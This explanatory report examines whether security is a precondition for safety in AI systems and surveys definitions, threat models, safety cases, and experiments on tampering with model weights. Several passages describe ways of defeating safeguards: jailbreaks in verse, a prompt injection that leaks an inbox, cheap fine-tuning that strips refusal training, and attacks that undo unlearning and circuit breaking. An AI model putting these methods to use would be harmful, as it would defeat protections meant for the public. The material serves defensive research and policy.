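# The relationship between security and other safety properties in AI systems

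## What do security and safety mean for an AI system?

Security protects an artificial intelligence (AI) system from attackers, while safety protects people and the system's surroundings from harm the system may do. Developers, customers and regulators also ask for privacy, fairness, reliability (the system keeps working as it should), resilience (it recovers when something goes wrong) and efficacy (it does the job it is for). It is an open question whether security is one more property that a separate team can add once the rest is finished, or whether the other properties fail without it. The answer depends a good deal on what these words mean, and the people who use them disagree.

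Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes safety from security the way engineers of dangerous machinery have long done. Safety aims to stop a system from harming its environment, while security aims to stop the environment, usually some hostile part of it, from harming the system. A self-driving car that misreads a scene and hits a pedestrian has failed on safety. If a thief copies the car's software, its security has failed, even though no one on the street is harmed.

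English has separate words for safety and security, but Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each use one word for both. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) urges Chinese engineers to adopt a separate word for security, because reviewers who read only "*anquan* risk" in a document cannot tell which kind of analysis it calls for. The overlap has also mattered in diplomacy, as *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) recounts. When the United States considered sharing nuclear know-how, it could often share safety techniques but not security ones, which might expose its own weak points. Negotiators therefore had to explain a distinction that the other side's language did not make.

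### What there is to attack

A modern AI model is stored as a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs suit the developer. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and retrain it. Developers of closed models keep the weights secret and sell access over the internet, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights and cannot later take them back.

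A capable model will by default attempt almost any request, so developers add safeguards, which here means any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes the two main kinds. One is further training that makes the model refuse certain requests, and the other is filters, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

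A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Jailbreaks can be simple. Rescorla cites an experiment in which researchers got past the safeguards of a variety of models by writing the forbidden request in verse. In a prompt injection, a web page, email or file that the model reads on the user's behalf contains hostile text, which the model wrongly follows as an instruction. The user may be innocent. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox might send its contents to a stranger. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data that make the trained model misbehave.

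Information security sorts the things worth protecting under three headings, and Qi and colleagues carry them over to AI:

- **Confidentiality** means that information stays out of reach of people who have no right to it. Neural networks memorise parts of their training data, and researchers have recovered large chunks of it word for word by querying finished models, commercial chatbots included.
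- **Integrity** means that the system performs its intended function, and its data stay as they were, free of unauthorised tampering. Refusing dangerous requests is part of a chatbot's intended function, so a jailbreak is an integrity failure.
- **Availability** means that people entitled to use the system can use it when they need it. "Sponge examples" are inputs that attackers construct to make a model burn as much energy and time as possible, and a flood of them can starve everyone else of service.

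The entry under integrity is contested. Critics of jailbreak research have pointed out that the bomb recipe a jailbroken chatbot produces tends to be naive and impractical, so nobody is in more danger than before. Qi and colleagues accept that the hazard was moderate when they wrote, but argue that the jailbreak still matters because an attacker has broken a safeguard the system should have, and the same break in a more capable model would do more damage. Two years later, Rescorla judged that existing models could already mount sophisticated cyber attacks, which supports their argument at least for computer crime.

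### Attackers and accidents

Another way to distinguish security from safety is by the cause of the harm, regardless of its direction. Security work starts from a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can do and what they want. Much safety work involves no attacker and deals with badly specified goals, unfamiliar conditions, and users who trust a wrong answer.

An AI product has many possible attackers. Rescorla lists the company that runs the model, the websites that supply its training data, its customers, the documents that customers feed it, and the outside systems it consults. Any of these may be hostile to the others. He adds that AI poses a difficulty of its own because even the designers cannot reliably predict how a model will respond to a new input, including one very close to an input it handled well in testing. Both accidents and attacks can result from this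 unpredictability, but an attacker deliberately searches for inputs that exploit it.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use an example from telecommunications to explain why accidents and attacks need different tools. Alice sends Bob a message $m$ over a noisy line. To catch accidental corruption, she attaches a checksum, a short number $S = \mathrm{CRC}(m)$ that anyone can compute from the message. Bob recomputes it from the message he received and compares the two. This works well against noise, but Eve can defeat it by changing the message and attaching a new checksum to match. To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, $\mathrm{MAC}(m, k)$, which depends on a secret key $k$ that only she and Bob hold. Both methods detect accidental changes, so an engineer who tested them only against noise might see no reason to use a secret key.

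The distinction between attackers and ordinary users is less clear with chatbots. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. Models also sometimes refuse harmless requests, so honest users learn to pressure them. Rescorla gives the example of someone who tells the model they will lose their job unless it helps, which a jailbreaker might also say.

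Classifying a problem as safety or security by the direction of the harm usually gives the same result as classifying it by cause, but misuse is an exception. Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a chatbot and has it write malware. This is a safety problem by direction, because the harm goes from the system to the world, but a security problem by cause, because there is an attacker. Much of the disagreement over definitions is about cases like this.

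### Average loss and worst loss

The presence of an attacker also changes the mathematics. Write $\theta$ for the choices that a developer controls (the weights, say), $x$ for a situation the system may meet, and $L(\theta, x)$ for the loss, a number that measures how bad the outcome is. Qi and colleagues observe that safety work in machine learning commonly tries to make the *average* loss small over the conditions $D$ that the developer expects:

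$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)]$$

Refusal training has this form. The developer collects a large set of requests that the model ought to turn down, and adjusts the weights to make harmful answers to them unlikely. Security work faces an opponent who picks $x$ from the set $A$ of inputs within reach, and who will pick the worst one. The developer therefore wants to make the *largest* loss small:

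$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x \in A} \; L(\theta, x)$$

The textbook example is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for the slightly altered input that most increases the model's error, trains the model on it, and repeats.

How far apart these two aims can be is clear from an illustration that Qi and colleagues use: a fault that accident triggers once in a million times may be one that an attacker can trigger every time. Averaged over ordinary use, the fault contributes a millionth of its damage, and a developer who looks only at the average will probably work on something else. The maximum is the full damage. (A millionth is not always small, by the way. Rescorla repeats a report that OpenAI was serving over two billion queries a day in 2025, and at that volume a one-in-a-million fault would turn up about two thousand times a day with no attacker anywhere. But those failures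 would fall on random users at random moments, and an attacker chooses both.)

The two fields therefore judge success differently. For safety, a measure that halves the number of accidents is worth having, whereas security researchers tend to write off a defence as soon as one adaptive attack (one tailored to that defence) succeeds. Qi and colleagues think that people often apply the wrong standard, and that jailbreaks do not show refusal training to be worthless. Refusal training reduces accidental harm, though it does little to stop a determined attacker.

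Safety is usually, but not always, a matter of averages. Khlaaf warns against borrowing failure rates from hardware, where parts wear out at random and engineers can measure how often. Software fails because of its design, and will fail the same way whenever the same conditions recur. Failures in machine learning are even harder to quantify, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, and no one has a sound method for assigning probabilities to the resulting failures. A safety engineer would therefore like to minimise the first formula, but in practice has to guess $D$.

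Software engineers have two standard defences against an opponent who searches for the worst case. Secure by design means removing whole classes of weakness through design choices before release. Defence in depth means using several protective layers so that one failure does not cause harm.

### Three things called "AI security"

The phrase "AI security" has at least three uses, so people who agree on what "security" means can still misunderstand each other. It can mean protecting AI systems from attack, which is how this report has used it so far. It can also mean using AI to attack or defend other computers, since a model that finds software vulnerabilities is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner. Or it can mean preventing the theft of leading laboratories' models, which overlaps with espionage and national security.

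*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda that covers all of these, drawing on more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and research. The item that scored highest for importance is a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Others in the top ten include tamper-resistant hardware to hold weights, permission rules for AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) and research into getting AI to write more secure code. Several of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security testing, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations, so the ranking is best read as expert opinion with a possible conflict of interest.

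A model can be stolen in two ways. An intruder may break into the developer's computers and copy the weights. Rescorla notes that this is the ordinary risk of keeping anything secret on a machine connected to the internet. Or a rival may query the model repeatedly and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, which produces an imitation rather than a copy of the weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI of doing this through more than three million exchanges.

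The rest of the discussion covers attacks on AI systems and the theft of models, not the use of AI to attack or defend other computer systems.

### Where the boundary is disputed

Disagreement over what "security" and "safety" mean is older than the current AI debate. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared how the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications industries defined the two words, and found inconsistencies and overlaps.

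Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as a system's capacity to avoid causing unintended harm and security as its resilience against intentional attack, so deliberate misuse mostly falls under security. They contrast this with the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, a scientific review with British government support, which counts the prevention of malicious use as part of safety. Qi and colleagues cite work by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors that places many security problems under safety, and a piece by Joseph Thacker that treats safety as part of security.

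The dispute that most affects what engineers check is about alignment, the fit between a system's behaviour and human values or intentions. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines safety as helping AI systems to behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". Khlaaf had objected to this sort of definition two years earlier, arguing that alignment with values is a requirement, a statement of what the system is for, and that a system can meet its requirements and still hurt someone. In her example, an automated car is required to get into the right lane for its next turn, which it could do by cutting off another driver. The separate safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another driver, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate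 or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

Her objection seems right. Cisco's wording also makes it hard to ask whether one property can fail while the others hold, because it includes reliability and fairness in the meaning of safety.

Definitions also affect funding and attention. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing those systems against adversaries. When Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 model, they found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a passage about AI security. Some writers distinguish the two concepts clearly and then deliberately combine them. For example, *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, separates undesirable behaviour from adversarial threats and then examines security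 "through the lens of user safety".

From here on, security means protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against deliberate attack. Safety means preventing harm that a system may do to people or its surroundings, whatever the cause. One event can be a failure of both, as when someone hijacks a self-driving car and crashes it. Lin and colleagues describe that crash as a safety failure, which fits a little awkwardly with separating safety from security by intent. Other definitions would settle whether security is a precondition for safety before anyone had examined a system. The answer would have to be no if safety excluded harm from attacks, and yes if security were simply a part of safety.

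## What does it mean to call security a precondition?

In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and 22 partner organisations, from 18 countries in all, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* for companies that build or run AI systems. In the introduction, the agencies call cyber security "a necessary precondition" for the safety, resilience, privacy, fairness, efficacy and reliability of AI systems. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors.

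The agencies call security a precondition only once and do not argue for the claim. Just before that, they write that AI must be secure and responsible for society to benefit fully from it, and just after, they warn that AI systems have new kinds of vulnerability. The rest of the document is practical advice, which is reasonable for guidelines but leaves unclear what the agencies meant by a precondition.

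The agencies come closest to an explanation when they summarize what their advice should achieve: AI systems that work as intended, are available when people need them, and do not reveal sensitive data to the wrong people. These are integrity, availability and confidentiality in plainer words. They are obviously connected with reliability, efficacy, resilience and privacy, but less obviously with fairness. The agencies leave tests of safety and fairness outside the scope of their guidelines.

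A necessary condition need not be a sufficient one, of course. The agencies do not claim that a secure system is thereby safe.

### Four readings of the claim

Someone who calls security a precondition for safety could mean that no insecure system is safe (the logical reading), or that nobody can justify calling a system safe without an argument about its security (the evidential reading). They could also mean that designers should settle security before anything else (the order-of-work reading), or that nobody should release a system until its security is adequate (the gate reading). Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

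A single system that is safe but insecure would refute the logical reading, and one is easy to imagine. A museum might use a model to sort beetle photographs by species and run it on a computer that any visitor could tamper with. The system would be insecure but still safe, because a vandal could do little worse than mislabel some beetles.

*The interaction between safety and security* (Hankin, 2017) reports a more serious objection. Some engineers argue that a system with insecure components can still be safe because of where those components sit and how the design constrains their effects. The NCSC similarly recommends that developers restrict what an AI component can do if it triggers actions such as changing files, using fail-safes that contain no AI if necessary. A defender of the logical reading could answer that the system as a whole is then secure even though the component is not.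 This is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that the AI model itself has to be secure.

The logical reading also fits badly with the agencies' own advice that developers should plan for the "inevitability of security incidents". If every AI system will suffer incidents, and only a system without them counts as safe, then no AI system is safe. The claim is more useful if "secure" means secure enough against the attackers a system will face. But then both security and safety's dependence on it are matters of degree.

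Qi and colleagues make a weaker claim and do give an argument for it. They describe an attacker compromising part of a system, which then behaves abnormally and hurts someone. Preventing the compromise is a matter of security, and it also prevents the harm, which is a matter of safety. They add that a compromise need not lead to harm, and conclude only that security can "oftentimes" be a precondition for safety. As with refusal training, a defence that attackers can bypass may still prevent accidents. Qi and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Dietterich, who found that one such defence made image classifiers substantially more robust to ordinary image corruption.

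On the evidential reading, the beetle sorter may be perfectly safe, but the museum cannot justify saying so until it has considered vandals, which would take about a minute. An argument that no attacker can reach a system, or could do any harm with it, is still an argument about security, so this reading requires little analysis for harmless systems and a great deal for dangerous ones. Refuting it would require showing that people can reliably predict the safety of a system exposed to attackers without analysing the attackers, perhaps from a long record of trouble-free operation. This seems unlikely to work, because such a record reflects past attackers, and attackers change their methods.

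The order-of-work reading is about cost and practicality. The NCSC and its partners argue that investing in security throughout a system's life will "prevent costly redesigns later". One could test this in ordinary software by checking whether teams that add security at the end get equally secure systems for the same money. However, the agencies tell developers to consider the threat model "alongside" other considerations, including functionality, user experience, performance, and ethical and legal requirements, rather than to design security first. Developers need to know what a system is for before they can work out who might attack it. Security can still be a precondition in the way that good brakes are a precondition for a safe car, even though engineers need a rough idea of the car's weight before they design the brakes.

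The gate reading is a policy, so a counterexample like the beetle does not refute it. Evidence that the policy makes people less safe on balance would count against it. For instance, it might keep a diagnostic tool off the market that would have prevented more harm than its attackers could have caused. The policy would also fail in practice if nobody could tell whether a system's security was adequate. The NCSC asks developers to release models only after an "appropriate and effective security evaluation", but sets no pass mark. The agencies mention tests for safety and fairness as further checks before release.

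If a safe system must be secure, then showing that it is safe involves showing that it is secure, so the logical reading implies the evidential one, but not vice versa. The gate reading follows from the evidential one only if we add the rule that nobody may release a system without a justified claim that it is safe. Neither the logical nor the evidential reading determines what a design team should work on first.

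The agencies' claim covers six properties, and the logical reading is much more plausible for some than for others. It is closest to being true for privacy, because privacy partly means that strangers cannot read people's data, which is confidentiality. But a company can also violate its users' privacy with data that no outsider ever touches. Resilience is similar to privacy if it includes recovering from attacks. The logical reading is least plausible for fairness. A lender's model may treat applicants fairly for years on a badly protected server, so long as nobody tampers with it. Good security doesn't guarantee fairness either, since a model may already be unfair when its developers finish training it. The evidential reading is easier to defend for fairness, because an audit no longer proves much if anyone could have altered the model since.

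### The locked door

Long before chatbots, engineers who connected power stations and pipelines to computer networks had to work out how safety and security affect each other. They distinguish four relations between the two. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (industrial control systems; Li and Hankin, 2015) credits the list to *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2010). Others credit a 2015 survey by Siwar Kriaa and co-authors, who included Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou.

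- Conditional dependency: safety relies on meeting some security requirement, or the other way round.
- Mutual reinforcement: a measure that improves safety also improves security, or the other way round. For example, the NCSC recommends monitoring an AI system's outputs, which can reveal both intruders and the harmless drift of data over time.
- Antagonism: the requirements or measures conflict.
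- Independence: neither affects the other.

To call security a precondition for safety is to claim that safety has a one-way conditional dependency on security. The other three relations are the ways this claim could be wrong or incomplete.

The usual illustration of antagonism is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, work through it in several modelling languages, including one called Event-B. Let $d = 1$ if the door is open and $d = 0$ if it is shut, and let $f = 1$ during a fire and $b = 1$ during a burglary. The safety and security requirements are

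$$f = 1 \Rightarrow d = 1, \qquad\qquad b = 1 \Rightarrow d = 0.$$

If there is a fire and a burglary at the same time, the door has to be both open and shut. The two requirements are therefore compatible only if fires and burglaries never coincide ($f = 0$ or $b = 0$ at every moment). Kolb and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic. A burglar might even make them coincide, since setting off a fire alarm is one way to release a fire-safety lock.

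Public buildings often avoid most of this conflict with a door that stays locked from the outside but opens from the inside when someone pushes a bar. The model above cannot represent such a door because it has only one variable for "open". Some antagonism between safety and security may likewise come from a particular design, or from how that design is described, so it is worth looking for a design that serves both before accepting a trade-off.

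Kolb and colleagues also tighten the definition of conditional dependency. In their version, which deals with unwanted events, event $B$ depends on event $A$ if $A$ happening implies that $B$ happens. If $A$ is a security breach and $B$ is harm to people, then calling security a precondition for safety means that *every* breach causes harm. This is the logical reading again, and stated this way it looks far too strong. A weaker version would be that a breach makes harm more likely:

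$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{breach}) > P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no breach}).$$

Hardly anyone would dispute this for a system that can hurt people. The interesting question is by how much.

Engineers lack good tools for analysing how safety and security interact. Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 methods for modelling the two together and found that none had introduced constructs specifically for their interactions, although five could express all four relations using general-purpose constructs. None offered a new measure of how strongly safety and security affect each other. Researchers had tried the methods only on small or medium-sized examples, and the largest tree-shaped model in the survey had 24 logic gates.

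Half of the methods combine fault trees with attack trees. A fault tree is a diagram of how small failures combine to cause a large one, and an attack tree does the same for the steps of an attack. They look alike, but their probabilities are calculated differently. Suppose either of two events would be enough to cause disaster. In a fault tree, the probability of disaster is the sum of the two events' probabilities, minus the probability that both happen. In an attack tree, it is the larger of the two probabilities, because the attacker will choose the more promising route. This is another form of the difference between average and worst loss, and it remains when the two trees are combined.

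Li and Hankin's main example is a hypothetical pipeline that contains several of the relations at once. Two sensors measure the pressure, and the safety requirement is that the pump and the valve must switch off when a sensor gives an abnormal reading. An attacker who jams the connections can prevent this, so safety depends on security. A backup that Li and Hankin call a reflex action then restores protection. In another scenario, a security patch makes the pipeline less safe by accidentally blocking the backup.

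To detect such cases, Li and Hankin list conditions that make a system state safe, unsafe, secure or insecure. A state's safety score is the number of safe conditions it meets minus the number of unsafe ones, and the security score works the same way. A change has conflicting effects if it raises one score and lowers the other. This measure is crude because a condition that means an explosion counts the same as one that means a minor leak. Still, it relates safety to security for a particular change, such as installing the patch, which seems more sensible than looking for one relation that holds for the whole system.

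### "If it's not secure, it's not safe"

Safety engineers also make a version of the precondition claim. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) subtitled their paper *Security-Informed Safety* "If it's not secure, it's not safe", a slogan they say people responsible for critical systems were starting to use. They argue that much of safety engineers' equipment now consists of standard parts on standard networks, and that its supposed isolation (the "air gap") is often a myth. Safety engineers had long assumed that malware could not affect this equipment because the hardware was custom-made or had no outside connection.

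Their main concern is the safety case, a structured document that the nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries, among others, must produce. It states claims about a system, gives evidence for them, and explains why the evidence supports the claims. The authors sketch a safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump, first without security and then with it.

The top-level claim is that the pump, once in use, does its job safely. This splits into a claim about the present and a claim about the future. The claim about the present depends on whether the staff have the right training, someone has configured the pump correctly, and the hospital bought a sound pump. Evaluators normally test a sample rather than the pump at the bedside, so the argument must also include a claim that the supplier delivers pumps equivalent to the sample. The claim about the future is that the pump, or something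 connected to it, will cope with events such as a component failure.

Adding security leaves the hazards as they were, since an overdose is the same hazard whoever causes it. Its likelihood changes, because the case can no longer rest on the assumption that everyone means well and now needs an explicit threat model. The claim that the delivered pump matches the sample gets much harder to defend, because somebody may have altered the pump on purpose. The claim about the future has to cover malicious events as well as component failures, and attackers improve over time, so protection that is adequate today may not last as long as the pump. The evidence is also less trustworthy, because someone might have rigged the software tool that checks the pump's code to leave out what it finds. Bloomfield and colleagues also add a new claim near the top, that the pump does not help anyone to attack it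 or anything else.

Some of these claims have close counterparts in AI. An evaluator needs to know that customers will get the model that was evaluated, and the NCSC advises developers to compute cryptographic hashes or signatures of the weights as soon as training ends. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, so a customer whose copy produces a different hash knows that the file has changed.

The slogan is stronger than the argument for it. Bloomfield and colleagues divide the issues that a "safe and secure" system raises into those that concern only security, only safety, or both. If some issues concern only security, a system can fail on them and remain safe, which the slogan, taken literally, rules out. Their sketch does support the evidential reading. Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016), in *Security-Informed Safety*, an article with the same main title, state outright that a safety case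 is "incomplete and unconvincing" without considering the impact of security.

Examining security can also strengthen a claim of safety. At a conference in 2013, Hugo Teso claimed that he could hijack an aircraft with an Android phone, and demonstrated the attack on a flight simulator. Netkachova and Bloomfield argue that a proper safety case would have helped to rebut him by showing how the simulated aircraft and its surroundings differed from certified flight systems. A manufacturer that had never considered attackers would have struggled to respond.

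All this rests on an outline and on professional experience, and the authors do not measure whether safety cases that include security prevent more accidents than those that do not. Several of them worked for Adelard, a consultancy that sells this kind of analysis. Safety cases must normally show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and the authors write that showing this for security risks "will be problematical".

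### Parallel disciplines or joint engineering?

Some people who think that security matters for safety still want different people to handle each. *Building Trust* (2024), by Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, recommends "distinct yet parallel structures" for AI security and AI safety. Security staff know about cryptography, networks and access control, while safety may call for philosophers, cognitive scientists and people who have moderated content on social media. The people to consult also differ, since the general public has an interest in what counts as harmful output but rarely in how a company patches its servers.

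Sidhpurwala and colleagues also argue from timing. They regard a security vulnerability as static because it exists from the moment someone writes the flawed code, and they say it needs a quick repair once found. Safety hazards, in their view, shift as society changes its mind about what is acceptable. This argument is rather weak because attackers can change even if the flaw does not, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues expect protection to weaken over time.

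The Red Hat paper warns that managing safety and security separately will leave unidentified risks, and it places the structures for both under a single risk management function. Its position is therefore closer to joint engineering than the word "parallel" suggests.

Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018) observe in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* that an attacker may be able to disable a safety mechanism remotely. They therefore want safety and security engineers to share their lists of hazards and threats, risk estimates and planned mechanisms. Kriaa and colleagues (2014) go further in *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* and rank all risks that could lead to a safety problem together, whether they come from accidents or attacks.

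There is also a commercial argument. Netkachova and Bloomfield point out that customers do not want to pay twice for assurance or discover late in a project that the safety and security requirements conflict. They give an example of a conflict that separate teams could easily miss. Engineers design many trains and power plants to stop when something goes wrong. This is sensible for safety, but it means an attacker can shut the system down just by making something go wrong.

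The precondition claim is about what safety depends on, whereas the other two positions are about who should do the work, so someone could accept the precondition claim and still prefer separate teams. The case for each position also depends on which of the four relations are most common. Separate teams will do well if most safety and security requirements are independent. If security measures often weaken safety, or safety measures often weaken security, the engineers need to work together. Putting security first makes most sense if conditional dependency is common and conflicts are rare.

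Experience with medical devices is evidence against assuming that a safety process will cover security without anyone mentioning it. Qi and colleagues report that American device makers already had to follow a risk management framework for safety, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that they considered cyber security.

### How much depends on exposure

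The weaker claim, that a breach makes harm more likely, leaves open how much security contributes to safety in a given case. A small calculation helps. Let $p$ be the probability that someone attacks a system in a given year, $h_A$ the probability of harm if they do, and $h_N$ the probability of harm if they do not. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = p \, h_A + (1 - p)\, h_N.$$

The numbers below are invented. Suppose that an attack leads to harm half the time ($h_A = 50\%$), and that without an attack the chance of harm is one in a thousand ($h_N = 0.1\%$). Compare two systems that are identical except that many people can reach the first and hardly anybody can reach the second.

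| | Exposed system | Isolated system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 1% | 0.001% |
| Chance of harm from an attack | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| Chance of harm without an attack | 0.099% | 0.1% |
| Total chance of harm | about 0.6% | about 0.1% |
| Share of the total due to attacks | about 83% | about 0.5% |

Both systems have the same flaws, and an attacker who reached either would be equally likely to cause harm. But attacks account for most of the risk in the exposed system and almost none in the isolated one. Harm is as likely to come from an attack as to occur without one when the annual probability of an attack is $p = h_N / (h_A + h_N)$, which here is about 0.2%, or one attack in 500 years.

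This gives a more exact sense in which security can be a precondition. Suppose the owner of the exposed system will accept a 0.2% chance of harm per year. Attacks alone contribute 0.5%, so the owner could eliminate every accident and still miss the target. The owner can meet it only by making attacks rarer or less damaging. For example, reducing $h_A$ from 50% to about 10% would be enough, even if the accident rate stayed the same. In general, if $p\,h_A$ is larger than the risk people will accept, no amount of other safety work can make the system safe enough. The isolated system meets the same target without further work on security.

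The calculation treats all harms as equally bad, which may understate the harm from attacks, since attackers may aim for the worst outcome available. In the isolated system, though, an attack would have to do about 200 times as much damage as an accident to matter equally. An attack on a system that could cause a catastrophe might well do that much damage, so isolation is a weaker excuse for neglecting security when the stakes are very high.

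A larger difficulty is that $p$ is hard to estimate. Qi and colleagues argue that historical data are a poor guide to attacks because adversaries keep changing their strategies. In 2016, Netkachova and Bloomfield counted only three publicly known cases in which a targeted intrusion had caused outages or physical damage, which is little data for estimating a probability. One of the three was the December 2015 attack that cut off power to 80,000 customers in Ukraine.

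The value of $p$ for a system can also change. The NCSC and its partners ask developers to consider their own "threat profile", and warn that some threats may grow as attackers come to see AI systems as valuable targets. A company can also raise $p$ without altering the model. If it lets an assistant that only its own staff could use read incoming email, anyone who knows an employee's address can try a prompt injection. The weight that security deserves depends on this exposure, and the company could learn very little about its new risk from an estimate made before the change.

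## What happens to safety when an AI system's security fails?

It is hard to know how often attackers will go after an AI system, but researchers can find out what an attack does by attacking a system themselves. Such experiments help to estimate $h_A$, the probability that an attack leads to harm. If an attack can cause harm only by defeating the system's safeguards, then

$$h_A = P(\text{safeguards fail} \mid \text{attack}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{attack, safeguards fail}).$$

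Most experiments measure only the first factor. For good ethical reasons, researchers use simulated environments or harmless substitutes for dangerous questions, so the second factor is still largely a matter of judgement.

An attacker can get at a model through its weights, its training data or its inputs, and the consequences differ a good deal.

### When attackers have the weights

Open-weight models are a good stand-in for stolen ones, because someone who steals a closed model can do the same things to it as someone who downloads an open one, including running it without the developer's filters. The danger comes from the stolen copy, since the theft doesn't change the developer's own copy and the original service stays as safe as it was.

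Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. Developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can use it to undo that training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20, made it follow nearly any harmful instruction. The experimenters used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers, so they did not need the model's weights. Fine-tuning on harmless examples could also weaken a model's refusals, so a customer might make a model less safe by accident.

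*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists similar results from other early studies. One group undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. Another group did something similar with only about a hundred examples.

Researchers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove, with limited success. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions cases in which ten unrelated examples were enough to undo the unlearning. Some defences are designed to resist fine-tuning, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are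 Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out that their designers assumed an attacker would have to fine-tune the model, and that simple attacks of other kinds also work.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developers reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. The paper adds that it is not yet clear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to such tampering to create a meaningful barrier to misuse.

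The effectiveness of refusal training depends heavily on preventing attackers from obtaining or retraining the model's weights. Retraining that removes refusals leaves most of the model's abilities intact, which is why the retrained model is useful to a criminal.

### A safeguard that can outlast a theft

Fine-tuning may be easy to undo because it changes so little. Jain and co-authors (2023) argued that it typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has, so a little more fine-tuning can bring them back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model entirely, so that someone who stole the weights would have none to restore. They removed material relevant to biological weapons from the data for pretraining, the long first stage of training on an enormous quantity of text.

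The filter had two stages. First, the researchers used another language model to compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. A small classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) could then separate the dangerous documents from ordinary biology. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

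O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless facts that indicate knowledge of more dangerous ones. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance in that format, and they were no worse than the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

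To simulate theft, the researchers then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, which the researchers reported as more than a tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards. Circuit breaking, one of the best of those safeguards, trains a finished model so that dangerous requests scramble its internal processing. It soon stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

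Circuit breaking did make up for a weakness of filtering. A model that lacks a fact can still use it if a user or a search tool puts it in the prompt. With another model's help, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract of a particular biology paper. Given the abstract, models with only filtering answered well, but models with both filtering and circuit breaking did not. The combination also held up better than either technique alone against some other attacks. But none of the defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract. That failure is slightly less worrying because an attacker who can find the right document may not need much help from the model.

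The paper concedes that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not a lot to withstand. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. The paper suggests that good data may be harder to get. The WMDP tests and datasets, a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material, cost over $200,000 to make, and the real material should be harder to assemble. If so, filtering could raise the cost of an attack from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands. But nobody has measured how much effort an attacker would have to put into the data for the attack to work.

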